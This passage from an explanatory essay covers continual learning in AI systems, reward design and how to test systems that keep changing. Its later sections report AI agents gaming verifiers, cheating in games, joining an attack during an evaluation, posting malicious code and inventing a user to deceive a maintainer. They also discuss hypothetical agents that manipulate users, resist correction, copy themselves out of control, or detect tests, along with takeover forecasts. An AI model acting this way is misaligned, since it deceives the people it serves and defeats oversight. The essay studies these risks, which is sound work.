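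Sutton's distinction limits what the proofs can show, but they are still evidence against another of his claims. He and Silver wrote that agents based on human data had lost the ability to discover things for themselves, but systems that began with human data have now made major discoveries in mathematics. Whether they can do the same in a laboratory depends on how well they learn from experiments that are slow, expensive and sometimes misleading. Almost none of the training with verifiable rewards described here gave them practice at this kind of learning.

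## Whether AI systems go on learning after release

No company can train a model on everything it will encounter in use, such as customers' private codebases, new software and preferences that nobody has written down. A released model's weights normally stay fixed, so it can keep what it learns from customers only in its context or in a file, unless the company trains it again.

### What a released model does with something new

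How well a model adapts within its context depends heavily on what the surrounding software keeps. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, the set of small games with no stated rules or goal, tripled when the software kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed old material to save space ("compaction"). With both settings on, the model solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official set-up.

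Newer models still depend on such memory. GPT-6.2 Astra's score rose from 70.3% to 100% with OpenAI's adapter. Faisal reports that the research group Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, using a system that can run offline. Learning this way can be expensive. ARC Prize puts the cost of GPT-6 Astra's run in the standard harness at $26,000.

A model loses what it works out in its context when the session ends, unless something saves it. In *Evolver*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe a product from their company, EvoMap, that turns records of an agent's past work into short strategy files. Each file lists steps to follow and the conditions in which they apply. A coding agent such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex receives the relevant files when it starts a later task.

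On a selected set of 320 paired runs, the files raised the success rate from 83.1% to 87.5% and cut token use by 24%. Fifteen runs succeeded only with the files, and one succeeded only without them. The software gave priority to files from the agent's earlier attempt at the same task. The result therefore shows that an agent can avoid repeating its exploration, but provides little evidence about whether it gets better at unfamiliar work.

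A company can also collect usage data and retrain the model for everyone, as Cursor does every few hours. Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Echo* for a tool that suggests code to developers at Tencent Cloud. When the tool makes a suggestion, the software records the code on either side of the cursor and, later, the code the developer has left in between. A language model trims that code to the length of one suggestion, and the tool is then trained to suggest the trimmed version. Developers accepted 25.7% of suggestions before this training and 35.7% afterwards.

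Cursor turns users' responses into a reward, whereas Echo trains its model to imitate their corrections. Echo's model is therefore given the right answer after each mistake, not just a score. But it can only learn solutions that its users could write.

Changing the weights for a single user is rare outside research. Wang, Gandhi and colleagues tried it with ten people in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (2026), training a small private add-on to the model's weights from each person's corrections. Few products do this, partly because of cost and partly because of two technical obstacles that affect any network that keeps training.

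### Catastrophic forgetting

A network's abilities share the same weights, so training it on a new task can ruin its performance on earlier ones. Suppose, for example, that a model with two weights predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has learned to output 1 for the input (1, 1), with both weights at 0.5. It then trains only on the input (1, 0), where the correct output is also 1. Because x₂ is 0, training doesn't change the second weight and raises the first to 1. The model now gets the new case right, but its output for (1, 1) has risen to 1.5.

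Weights of 1 and 0 would have handled both cases. Training would have found them if the old example had stayed in the data, so the usual remedy is replay, which mixes old examples with new ones. Replay suits a company that retrains centrally and has kept its data. It is less practical for a robot that has to learn from each event as it happens, and Oak Lab has ruled out replay.

James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a method in 2017 that needs no old examples. It makes important weights harder to change:

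total loss = loss on the new task + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is a weight's old value, Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on that weight, and λ sets the strength of the protection. Protecting a weight makes it less available for new learning. Sutton's proposal to give each weight its own step size involves the same trade-off.

Developers can also freeze the original weights and train only an add-on, as Wang and colleagues did. The combined model may still lose old abilities, but removing the add-on restores them.

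### Loss of plasticity

A network can also lose its ability to learn, whether or not it remembers its old tasks. One cause affects units that output max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of their inputs. If training pushes z below zero for every input, the unit always outputs 0. Its gradient is then 0 too, so further training can't reactivate it. Growing weights can slow learning without stopping it, since a step of 0.01 changes a weight of 0.1 by a tenth but a weight of 10 by only a thousandth.

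Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues, including Sutton, gave the best-known demonstration in "Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning" (*Nature*, 2024). They trained image networks on thousands of tasks in a row, each of which required telling two kinds of object apart. They scored a network only on its current task, so forgetting earlier tasks could not lower its score. In a preprint of the study, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a simple linear model.

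Their remedy, continual backpropagation, adds a few steps to ordinary training:

1. For each unit, the algorithm keeps a running average of its usefulness, which is the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights.
2. It occasionally picks one of the least useful units, leaving out any that are too new to judge.
3. It gives that unit new random incoming weights, like those of an untrained network.
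4. It sets the unit's outgoing weights to zero, so that the replacement doesn't disturb what the network already does.

At a rate of one in 100,000 units per step, a layer of 512 units has one unit replaced with a new one about every 200 steps. With these infrequent replacements, the networks kept learning throughout the sequence.

Those networks were small and worked mostly with images. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) looked for the same problem in language models with 5 million to 314 million weights, excluding those that represent the vocabulary. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, then repeated the cycle. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese and measured how quickly it learned.

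Every model eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest got worse right after the first cycle, while a model with 83 million weights kept improving until the seventh. The decline was small. It also appeared in three models trained on all eight languages mixed together, so sudden changes of task can't be the only cause.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a formula to the point at which the decline begins:

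T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks and P is the number of weights. Doubling a model's size delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8, so the researchers conclude that size alone won't prevent it. For a model with a billion weights, the formula predicts a decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens. This fits an earlier study, which found that models of roughly that size became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens.

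The formula is less worrying for the largest models. For a model with a trillion weights, it predicts that the decline would start at around 540 trillion tokens, well beyond the tens of trillions that companies have typically reported using. Such a model would be 3,000 times larger than any in the experiment, so the estimate could be badly wrong. But if it is even roughly right, forgetting will be a problem for large language models long before loss of plasticity is.

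It is also unclear whether continual backpropagation would help them. In the 53-million-weight model, more than 95% of the units in one layer had become nearly inactive, which is the kind of damage the algorithm repairs. But the 12-million-weight model lost the most plasticity, even though its share of inactive units had stopped rising. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues mention continual backpropagation as a possible remedy but didn't test it. *FIRE* (2026) proposes another way of partly resetting a network. It reports that resetting every weight works badly when a language model continues pretraining, presumably because the model has too much to relearn.

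### Games with hidden rules

An agent that improves at a familiar task may only be recalling something from pretraining. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) therefore invented 20 text games with hidden and often perverse rules for *Learn2Play Bench*. In an office game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion but hard work doesn't. In another game, the player serves dishes to a king and has to infer his tastes from what he refuses. Agents played each game for five or ten rounds, with no change to their weights. In half the games, details such as the menu changed between rounds while the underlying rule stayed the same.

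Between 21 and 30 college students also played each game, without AI tools or code, and could earn a bonus for a top score. A score of 100 is the best result the researchers could prove or estimate.

| Player | Best round | Average over all rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 |
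| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenCode | 74.5 | 53.8 |
| Average student | 43.6 | 31.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 |

Li and colleagues emphasise that the best people beat the best agent. But the top row takes the best of up to 30 students separately for each game, while an agent's figure averages its best rounds from three attempts. The typical student did much worse than most of the agents. A fairer reading is that good agents now learn these games better than most people do, though some people still find strategies the agents miss.

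The best students outperformed the best agents at GemForge, where players discover recipes for gems, and at Grapevine, where they work out how effects spread through a hidden network. The best agents did better at RedEye, which requires a long rescue plan, and at Model Auditor, where the player probes a machine and predicts its outputs. In Model Auditor, agents could write programs to work out the machine's rules. The two highest-scoring students in that game had almost stopped testing the machine by the fourth round.

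People also varied their play more. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity between actions in consecutive rounds was 0.54 for the top students and 0.66 for agents. After a setback, the students set a new personal best in the next round 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents, but the student figure is based on only 39 setbacks.

The agents' improvement came from what they had stored. Claude Opus 5's score fell by 5.1 points from the early rounds to the late ones when it kept nothing between rounds, but rose by 11.4 points when it received complete records of earlier rounds. It is less clear whether complete records are better than summaries. Complete records worked best for Kimi K3, but Opus 5 reached higher peaks with two methods that condensed its experience. Summaries can also preserve mistakes. In one GemForge run, a single failed combination led to a standing instruction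 to avoid a whole class of combinations, including one that would have worked.

Some agents remembered what had worked without understanding why. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points per round when a game stayed the same, but by only 2.2 when its details changed. For Opus 5, the figures were 4.1 and 3.5. Moving Opus 5 from OpenCode to Claude Code raised its best score by more than seven points, so how much an agent learns after release also depends partly on what its developers built in.

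### Learning from people at work

Wang and colleagues studied a more ordinary kind of learning, in which an agent adapts to its user. Thirty people each did 20 tasks with an agent, either writing abstracts for research papers or making charts. They could message the agent, edit its work, change its plan or correct the criteria it was trying to meet.

For ten people, a language model turned these actions into notes and skill files. For another ten, training changed the weights to favour the final version of each piece of work over the agent's first attempt. The other ten worked with an agent that didn't adapt. The table shows how many of a person's criteria the agent met before that person helped with the task.

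| Method | Abstracts: unadapted agent | Abstracts: adapted agent | Charts: unadapted agent | Charts: adapted agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notes and skill files | 81.7% | 85.4% | 77.0% | 86.9% |
| Changed weights | 82.8% | 86.5% | 69.0% | 81.1% |

Both methods worked within 20 tasks, with similar gains. Wang and colleagues also found that agents learned much the same kinds of knowledge with either method. Agents easily learned rules that a person could state, such as preferred terms and formatting. They met 94% of the requirements about web-page conventions in charts. They learned less about how to frame a research problem or which part of a chart to highlight, where people rely more on judgement.

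On 30 new tasks, agents with changed weights gained about 5 points in both kinds of work, compared with 3.3 and 2.2 for agents that used notes. That could mean knowledge in the weights generalises better, but each figure comes from only five people, and different people tested each method. The agents with changed weights also read 63% fewer input tokens for abstracts and 88% fewer for charts, because they didn't have to reread their notes.

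### Models that change their own weights

In the systems described so far, people designed the procedure that updates the weights. Some researchers have given part of that job to the model. In "Self-Adapting Language Models" (2025), Adam Zweiger and colleagues at MIT had a model read a passage, write its own training examples about it, and then train on them. Reinforcement learning taught the model to write more useful examples. It then correctly answered 47% of questions about the passages without rereading them, compared with 33.5% after training on the passages alone. But as it trained on more passages one after another, it got worse at questions about the earlier ones, another case of catastrophic forgetting.

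In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) had a model edit its own weights without any conventional training. They gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, access to those weights and to its graded answers on practice mathematics problems. The model could write code to change the weights and compare the edited version with the original, but the software blocked the gradient calculations that conventional training relies on. After a final check on problems it hadn't seen, the model could submit its edit or withdraw it.

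In the most successful session, the model made the same change to all 48 of its linear-attention layers so that they would retain old information for less time. Its accuracy on 490 new problems rose from 57.2% to 63.8%.

Many of the model's wrong answers came from reasoning that repeated itself until it reached the length limit. The edit taught the model no new mathematics, but it cut the share of answers that reached the limit from 33.6% to 26.1%, which is enough to account for the whole gain.

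Five of the eight sessions ended with no edit, and one of the three submitted edits made no clear difference. Fan and colleagues plot the results as a line that only rises, but each session started from the original weights, so the edits don't build on one another. Three unrelated edits would come out in ascending order by chance one time in six.

Smaller versions of the model did much worse. The version with 2 billion weights made no edits, and the 4-billion version withdrew its edits after they cut its score to zero in its own tests. The 9-billion version submitted a change that cut its score on new problems from 47.5% to zero.

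The largest model also partly repaired a damaged copy of itself. The researchers had overwritten part of one of the copy's matrices with noise, which left it unable to solve anything. The model found the damaged matrix because its largest weight was 1,397 times the typical one. It then capped the extreme values in that matrix and in 19 healthy ones, which raised the copy's score to 33%, compared with 58.5% for an undamaged model. Capping only the damaged matrix would have raised the score to 55%.

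These results show that a model can diagnose and adjust its own weights, but they do not yet show that it can store a growing body of experience in them. A model that edits its own weights is also no longer exactly the same as the version its developer tested.

### Whether notes and context count as learning

Sutton doesn't count notes or context as learning, because the weights never change. This view is stricter than the one in his 2025 essay with Silver, where an agent could adapt by any means. Byrnes's example of linear algebra gives some support to the stricter view, since a fixed network may lack the concepts a note depends on.

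Notes are also limited by the size of the context. Suppose an agent reads and writes 50 tokens a second for eight hours a day. It will accumulate 1.4 million tokens of experience daily, more than a million-token context can hold. It must then summarise or search its records, and may lose the detail that would have corrected a mistake.

On the opposing view, a system has learned if experience makes it lastingly better at later tasks, wherever it stores the result. In "The Extended Mind" (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made a similar argument about Otto, an imaginary man with Alzheimer's disease who writes addresses in a notebook and consults it as other people consult their memory. They held that the notebook's contents are among Otto's beliefs. By the opposing view's standard, the agents in Learn2Play Bench and the island agents all learned. One of the island agents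 lost a skill when researchers deleted the notes about it.

Sutton's position is most plausible for skills and concepts that take long practice to acquire, such as riding a bicycle, which Otto couldn't learn from his notebook. It is least plausible for local facts about one office or client, which can be written down like the museum's location in Otto's notebook. Such facts are, however, a large part of what the big world hypothesis is about.

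The disagreement is partly about the word "learning", but it also leads to different predictions. Researchers could test these by inventing a branch of mathematics in, say, ten chapters, each using concepts from the one before. They would give two copies of a model the same lessons and exercises. One copy could write unlimited notes but would keep its weights fixed. The other would update its weights and lose its notes after each chapter. Both would then face new problems with the same amount of computation per answer, since a copy with notes and unlimited time could work everything out again from the beginning. The researchers would also retest old abilities, in case updating the weights had caused the second copy to lose some of them.

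If Sutton and Byrnes are right, the note-taker should keep up in the early chapters and fall further behind as the concepts accumulate. If it keeps up to the end, there is little practical reason to deny that it has learned. The study by Wang and colleagues comes closest to this comparison, but it covered only 20 tasks per person. It also tested preferences about abstracts and charts, which don't build on one another as mathematical concepts do.

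## Where a system's objectives come from and how they can be checked

If a system keeps learning, its aims can change as well as its abilities. An aim here means an outcome that the system tends to bring about across many situations, whether or not anyone intended it. Human text, reward and built-in drives affect a system's aims in different ways, so the dispute about where ability comes from is also partly about safety.

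### Aims from text, from reward and from design

In pretraining, a model learns to continue text as its writers did. If they usually answered questions politely, the model will tend to do the same, although nobody rewarded it for politeness. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) therefore thinks people can mostly take a chatbot's kindness at face value, as a habit inherited from human writers. But human writing also contains plenty of fraud and cruelty, and a model can inherit those habits too.

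A reinforcement learner picks up whatever behaviour brings reward. In an example from Byrnes, an agent that cares only about ice cream sees a man queue for some. It learns that queuing is a way to get ice cream, but not that it ought to wait its turn, so it will push in if that is quicker and nobody stops it. Most people feel some obligation to queue because they care about fitting in and about what others think of them.

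Evolution probably built some concern for others into people, along with hunger, curiosity and a fear of heights. Engineers can write drives into machines too, for example by rewarding an agent for improving its predictions. A drive doesn't fully determine an aim, because what satisfies it is learned from experience. Our ancestors hunted when they were hungry, whereas we go to supermarkets. Byrnes would like to give machines something like human compassion, but says nobody yet understands how the brain produces it well enough to write the code.

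### A reward function that learns from its user

Silver and Sutton accept that a single measured signal, such as profit or heart rate, can't tell a general-purpose assistant everything its user wants. Silver and Sutton therefore suggest making the reward function a neural network that learns what to reward:

1. The user states a goal, such as "improve my fitness".
2. The reward network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and selects relevant signals such as heart rate, sleep and steps taken.
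3. It combines them into one number, and the agent learns by trial and error to increase that number.
4. The user says how satisfied they are with the results.
5. Training adjusts the reward network in response, and the agent starts to pursue the new reward.

They call this bi-level optimisation, because one learning process sits on top of another:

lower level: find the policy π that earns the most total reward under R

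upper level: change R so that the resulting π gets better feedback from the user

The scheme needs little human effort. The user gives an occasional opinion, while the agent learns from thousands of measurements.

Silver and Sutton don't give numbers for their fitness example, but some invented ones show how it might work. Suppose the reward network starts with

reward = thousands of steps + 2 × hours of sleep − 0.2 × resting pulse

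| What the agent brings about | Steps | Sleep (hours) | Resting pulse | Reward at first | Reward after a correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 5,000 | 7 | 70 | 5 | 0.25 |
| Regular exercise | 8,000 | 7.5 | 65 | 10 | 2.4 |
| Step tracker on a paint shaker | 30,000 | 7 | 70 | 30 | 1.5 |
| Heavy sedation | 1,000 | 12 | 60 | 13 | 12.05 |

Regular exercise doubles the reward, as the user would hope. But strapping the tracker to a paint shaker, an example from Byrnes, earns three times as much without improving the user's health. Suppose the user complains, and training cuts the weight on steps from 1 to 0.05. The shaker now scores less than exercise, but sedation scores far more than either. The user can complain again, but only after the agent has used each shortcut.

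The user might also fail to notice. Someone who sees only a weekly summary with a rising step count may report being delighted, and the upper level will then reinforce the mistake. A related objection appears in *Experience Is More Than Reward*, an August 2026 essay, which agrees with Silver and Sutton that agents should learn from results but says they don't explain which observations should become rewards or which should take priority when two conflict.

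### The safety benefits and risks they claim

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that learning from experience will increase some risks. An agent that pursues long-term goals on its own gives people fewer chances to step in. One that has moved away from human ways of thinking may also be harder to understand.

In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton expect safety benefits from agents that keep learning. A fixed system may carry on as before when its hardware fails or a pandemic changes how people live, whereas a learning agent could notice and adjust. It could also notice that its behaviour was upsetting people and stop.

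Another benefit, according to Silver and Sutton, is that people could correct a bad reward function little by little. Their example is the thought experiment in which a machine told to maximise the number of paperclips turns all of Earth's resources into them. If the reward were adaptable, they argue, signs of human concern would change the machine's goal long before that happened. They compare this to the way people set goals for one another and revise them when someone exploits a loophole. They add that, as with people, perfect alignment (a match between a system's aims and what people want) is not guaranteed.

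"Welcome to the Era of Experience" suggests that the time real-world experiments take may limit how fast AI systems can improve themselves. That is plausible for drug development, but programming and AI research happen largely on computers, where a system can run many trials quickly.

### Byrnes's objections

Byrnes agrees with Silver and Sutton that the most powerful future systems will learn mainly by reinforcement learning. He finds this alarming because nobody has a reward function that would give such a system acceptable aims.

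He argues that user feedback is another signal the agent can game. A powerful enough agent could get good feedback by threatening or manipulating the user, and could stop the user from switching it off. An agent with five years to help someone learn Spanish might gather money and bribe the examiner.

Byrnes calls the set of possible reward functions a "snake pit". If every one of them would lead a powerful agent to do harm, a clever method of choosing between them won't help. The fitness example has this property. Let a, b and c be the weights on steps, sleep and a low pulse, none of them negative. For exercise to beat the paint shaker,

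22a < 0.5b + 5c

and for it to beat sedation,

7a > 4.5b + 5c

The first condition requires 0.5b + 5c to be larger than 22a, and the second requires it to be smaller than 7a. These can't both be true, so no choice of weights puts exercise first. A real reward network could avoid this particular problem, for instance by ignoring sleep beyond nine hours or adding a blood test. Byrnes predicts, reasonably but without proof, that a capable agent would find a way around those fixes too.

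Byrnes's objection about timing is more damaging to the idea of gradual correction. An agent of this kind chooses a plan using its learned estimate of how good the plan is, and receives the reward only after it has acted. This is usually fine, because the agent can do better next time. But if the plan is to copy itself to computers its developers don't control, the correction comes too late. A good planner would also foresee that people might correct it, and treat this as an obstacle. Byrnes considers limiting the agent to short-term rewards, such as fitness over the next hour, but notes that this would give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

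Silver had partly addressed these worries in a podcast interview that Byrnes quotes. He said a system whose overall goal was human well-being would notice signs of distress and change its behavior, though he didn't claim to have the answers and thought an enormous amount of research was needed. Byrnes responds that such a system could also reduce the signs of distress by changing the people who show them.

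Sutton replied to Byrnes on X and has also spoken about the subject more generally. According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued at a 2023 event that giving advanced AI agents autonomy may one day be desirable and even necessary. The Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) quotes him as saying that certain organisations and people stoke fear of AI and benefit from it. Neither statement includes the reward function that Byrnes asked for. The question has since become more practical because Silver's company is building systems that learn continuously, according to Sovereign AI (2026), a British government body that has invested in the company.

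A commenter on Byrnes's post argued more hopefully that companies may have to solve the gaming problem anyway to build very capable systems, since a model that cheats on its programming exercises doesn't learn to program. Byrnes replied that he expected ordinary fixes to keep working for now, because if a model can learn that correct answers are good, it can also learn that flagrant lying is bad. He expects these fixes to fail only later, when systems can plan ways around their developers.

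### Evidence that trained systems game their scores

A small artificial task shows how gaming can arise in training. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a model must replace each of six digits with a pair of digits by a given rule, producing a 12-digit answer. The automatic checker tests only the last pair. All the digits are 1s and 2s, so a random guess passes one time in four, but only one guess in 4,096 is completely right. A correct answer and a wrong one with the right ending receive the same reward, so the reward does not steer training toward the correct one.

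The same work studies audits as a remedy. Suppose auditors fully check one answer in 20, and a faulty answer they catch scores −20 instead of 1. A faulty answer that passes the automatic checker then scores 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 20 = −0.05 on average, so cheating is no longer worthwhile. This supports Silver and Sutton's hope that a little human feedback can guide a lot of learning, as long as the auditors can recognise faults.

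Language models also take such shortcuts on less artificial tasks. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models puzzles that required finding a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, including GPT-5 and Olmo3, often listed the answer for each train instead, which satisfied the checker without stating any rule. Models without that training, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, didn't do this. The two groups also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the training caused the shortcuts.

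*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a broader study. It uses eight kinds of task, five of them unrelated to coding, in which a model can score well by doing something the designer didn't intend. Every model tested did so at a noticeable rate in most of the eight. Reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the rate substantially, and precautions at the time of use lowered it but didn't eliminate it. Grok 4 gamed the tasks most often and Claude models least, so developers' choices seem to matter.

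*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models in text games that offered a way to cheat. Most of the models cheated more as the games got harder, and telling them to obey the rules helped only partly.

In a comment on OpenAI's o3, Byrnes cautioned against treating all such behaviour as reward gaming, pointing out that people had caught the model lying and cheating in use, when it receives no reward. Lying and cheating might have earned it rewards in training, but outsiders didn't know whether they had. The same caution applies to tests of finished models, though the effect that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found makes training a likely cause of the behaviour.

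METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI agents that joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. This fits the idea that training on scores makes systems pursue high scores, but one incident can't establish where that aim came from.

Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI models on people's ratings, warned in Toronto in November 2026 of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026). He argued that training rewards systems for scoring well rather than for helping people, and that systems are learning to game the grading. His example was a Claude agent that posted malicious code during a safety test, then invented a second user to persuade the software's maintainer that the code was reasonable.

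Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He puts the risk of a takeover in the coming year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He told Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*) that better graders and fixes for known cheats should help for the next few generations of models, but that he doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. His doubts apply to Silver and Sutton's scheme, because it too relies on human feedback to correct the system.

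Other researchers are less worried. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026. METR's progress report that June (METR, 2026) found that agents routinely deceived people or overstepped limits to finish hard tasks, but METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. The evidence that systems game their scores is therefore good, but Christiano's takeover estimate is a forecast that goes well beyond it.

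### Testing a system that keeps changing

Testers can examine a fixed model for weeks before release, and their results will still apply to the model that customers use. A system that keeps learning is harder to check this way. Cursor updates its model about every five hours, so it could ship 67 new versions during a two-week test of the first.

Rare faults are especially hard to rule out. To be 95% confident that a system does something dangerous less than once in 10,000 tasks, testers need to watch about 30,000 tasks without an incident. Strictly speaking, they must start again with each new version. Small changes can also add up. If every update makes a dangerous act 1% more likely, testers won't detect the change by comparing one version with the next, but after 300 updates, which Cursor makes in about two months, the act is about 20 times as likely. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*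 (2026), a survey of agents that operate computers, warns of this kind of build-up in agents that improve themselves.

An agent like Sutton's OaK wouldn't have versions, because it would change with every event. Testers could examine a frozen copy, but the original would keep changing. Robots that left the factory identical would also become different as each adapted to its own building, so a test of one would gradually become less informative about the rest.

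Freezing the weights solves only part of the problem, because a tested model can still learn bad behaviour from its own notes. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, agents that kept a memory from one game to the next tended to go on cheating once they had started. Fixed models can also behave differently under test. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's warning that AI systems can recognise a test and already adjust to what they think the evaluator is looking for.

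Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position* that fixed systems are not safer, because machines wear out, laws change and users want new things. A fixed policy will then either get worse, perhaps dangerously, or need people to step in. In their simulation of a pendulum whose joint slowly rusts, a fixed controller eventually fails, while one that keeps learning continues to work.

Lyft offers a practical example of how to check a system that keeps learning. In 2021 it began using such a system to match drivers with passengers. Lyft's team admitted that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", so before using the system everywhere, they repeatedly switched between it and the old one in live service to compare the results. The new system went on to bring in more than $30 million in extra revenue a year. Behdin and colleagues recommend similar checks throughout a system's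 life, with constant monitoring of safety limits and a fallback policy ready to take over.

However, correcting errors doesn't require a system that updates itself, because a company can also retrain a fixed model and test it before release. Behdin and colleagues reply that this limits improvement to what people notice and know how to fix, but that limit may be worth having for a powerful system. They also restrict their argument to systems with a feedback signal that people can trust. Lyft can count completed rides fairly reliably, but Byrnes objects that a powerful agent would corrupt the signal.

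Several proposals from 2026 would make testing a routine part of updating. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends that developers turn past failures into a growing set of tests and run them before every update, including updates to prompts and stored memories. A new version would first run alongside the old one or serve a small share of users, and the old version would return automatically if results got worse. Comparing each version with the original, not only with the one before it, would also help catch slow drift.

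*Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) says that a robot that chooses its own tasks may do well on a fixed test by avoiding whatever it is bad at. It therefore proposes evaluating how the robot changes over time, including after changes to its body. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for clear criteria for releasing, updating and withdrawing agents, with requirements that depend on how much an agent can do on its own and how sensitive its work is.

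*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* acknowledges that these checks slow learning. A coding assistant can wait a day for an update, but a robot that needs approval before it revises its estimate of how long a door takes to open loses most of the benefit of learning on the spot. Developers could let it change such estimates freely within set limits and require tests for anything larger. They would then have to decide in advance which changes are harmless, and Byrnes would expect a capable enough agent to find the changes they had wrongly judged harmless.
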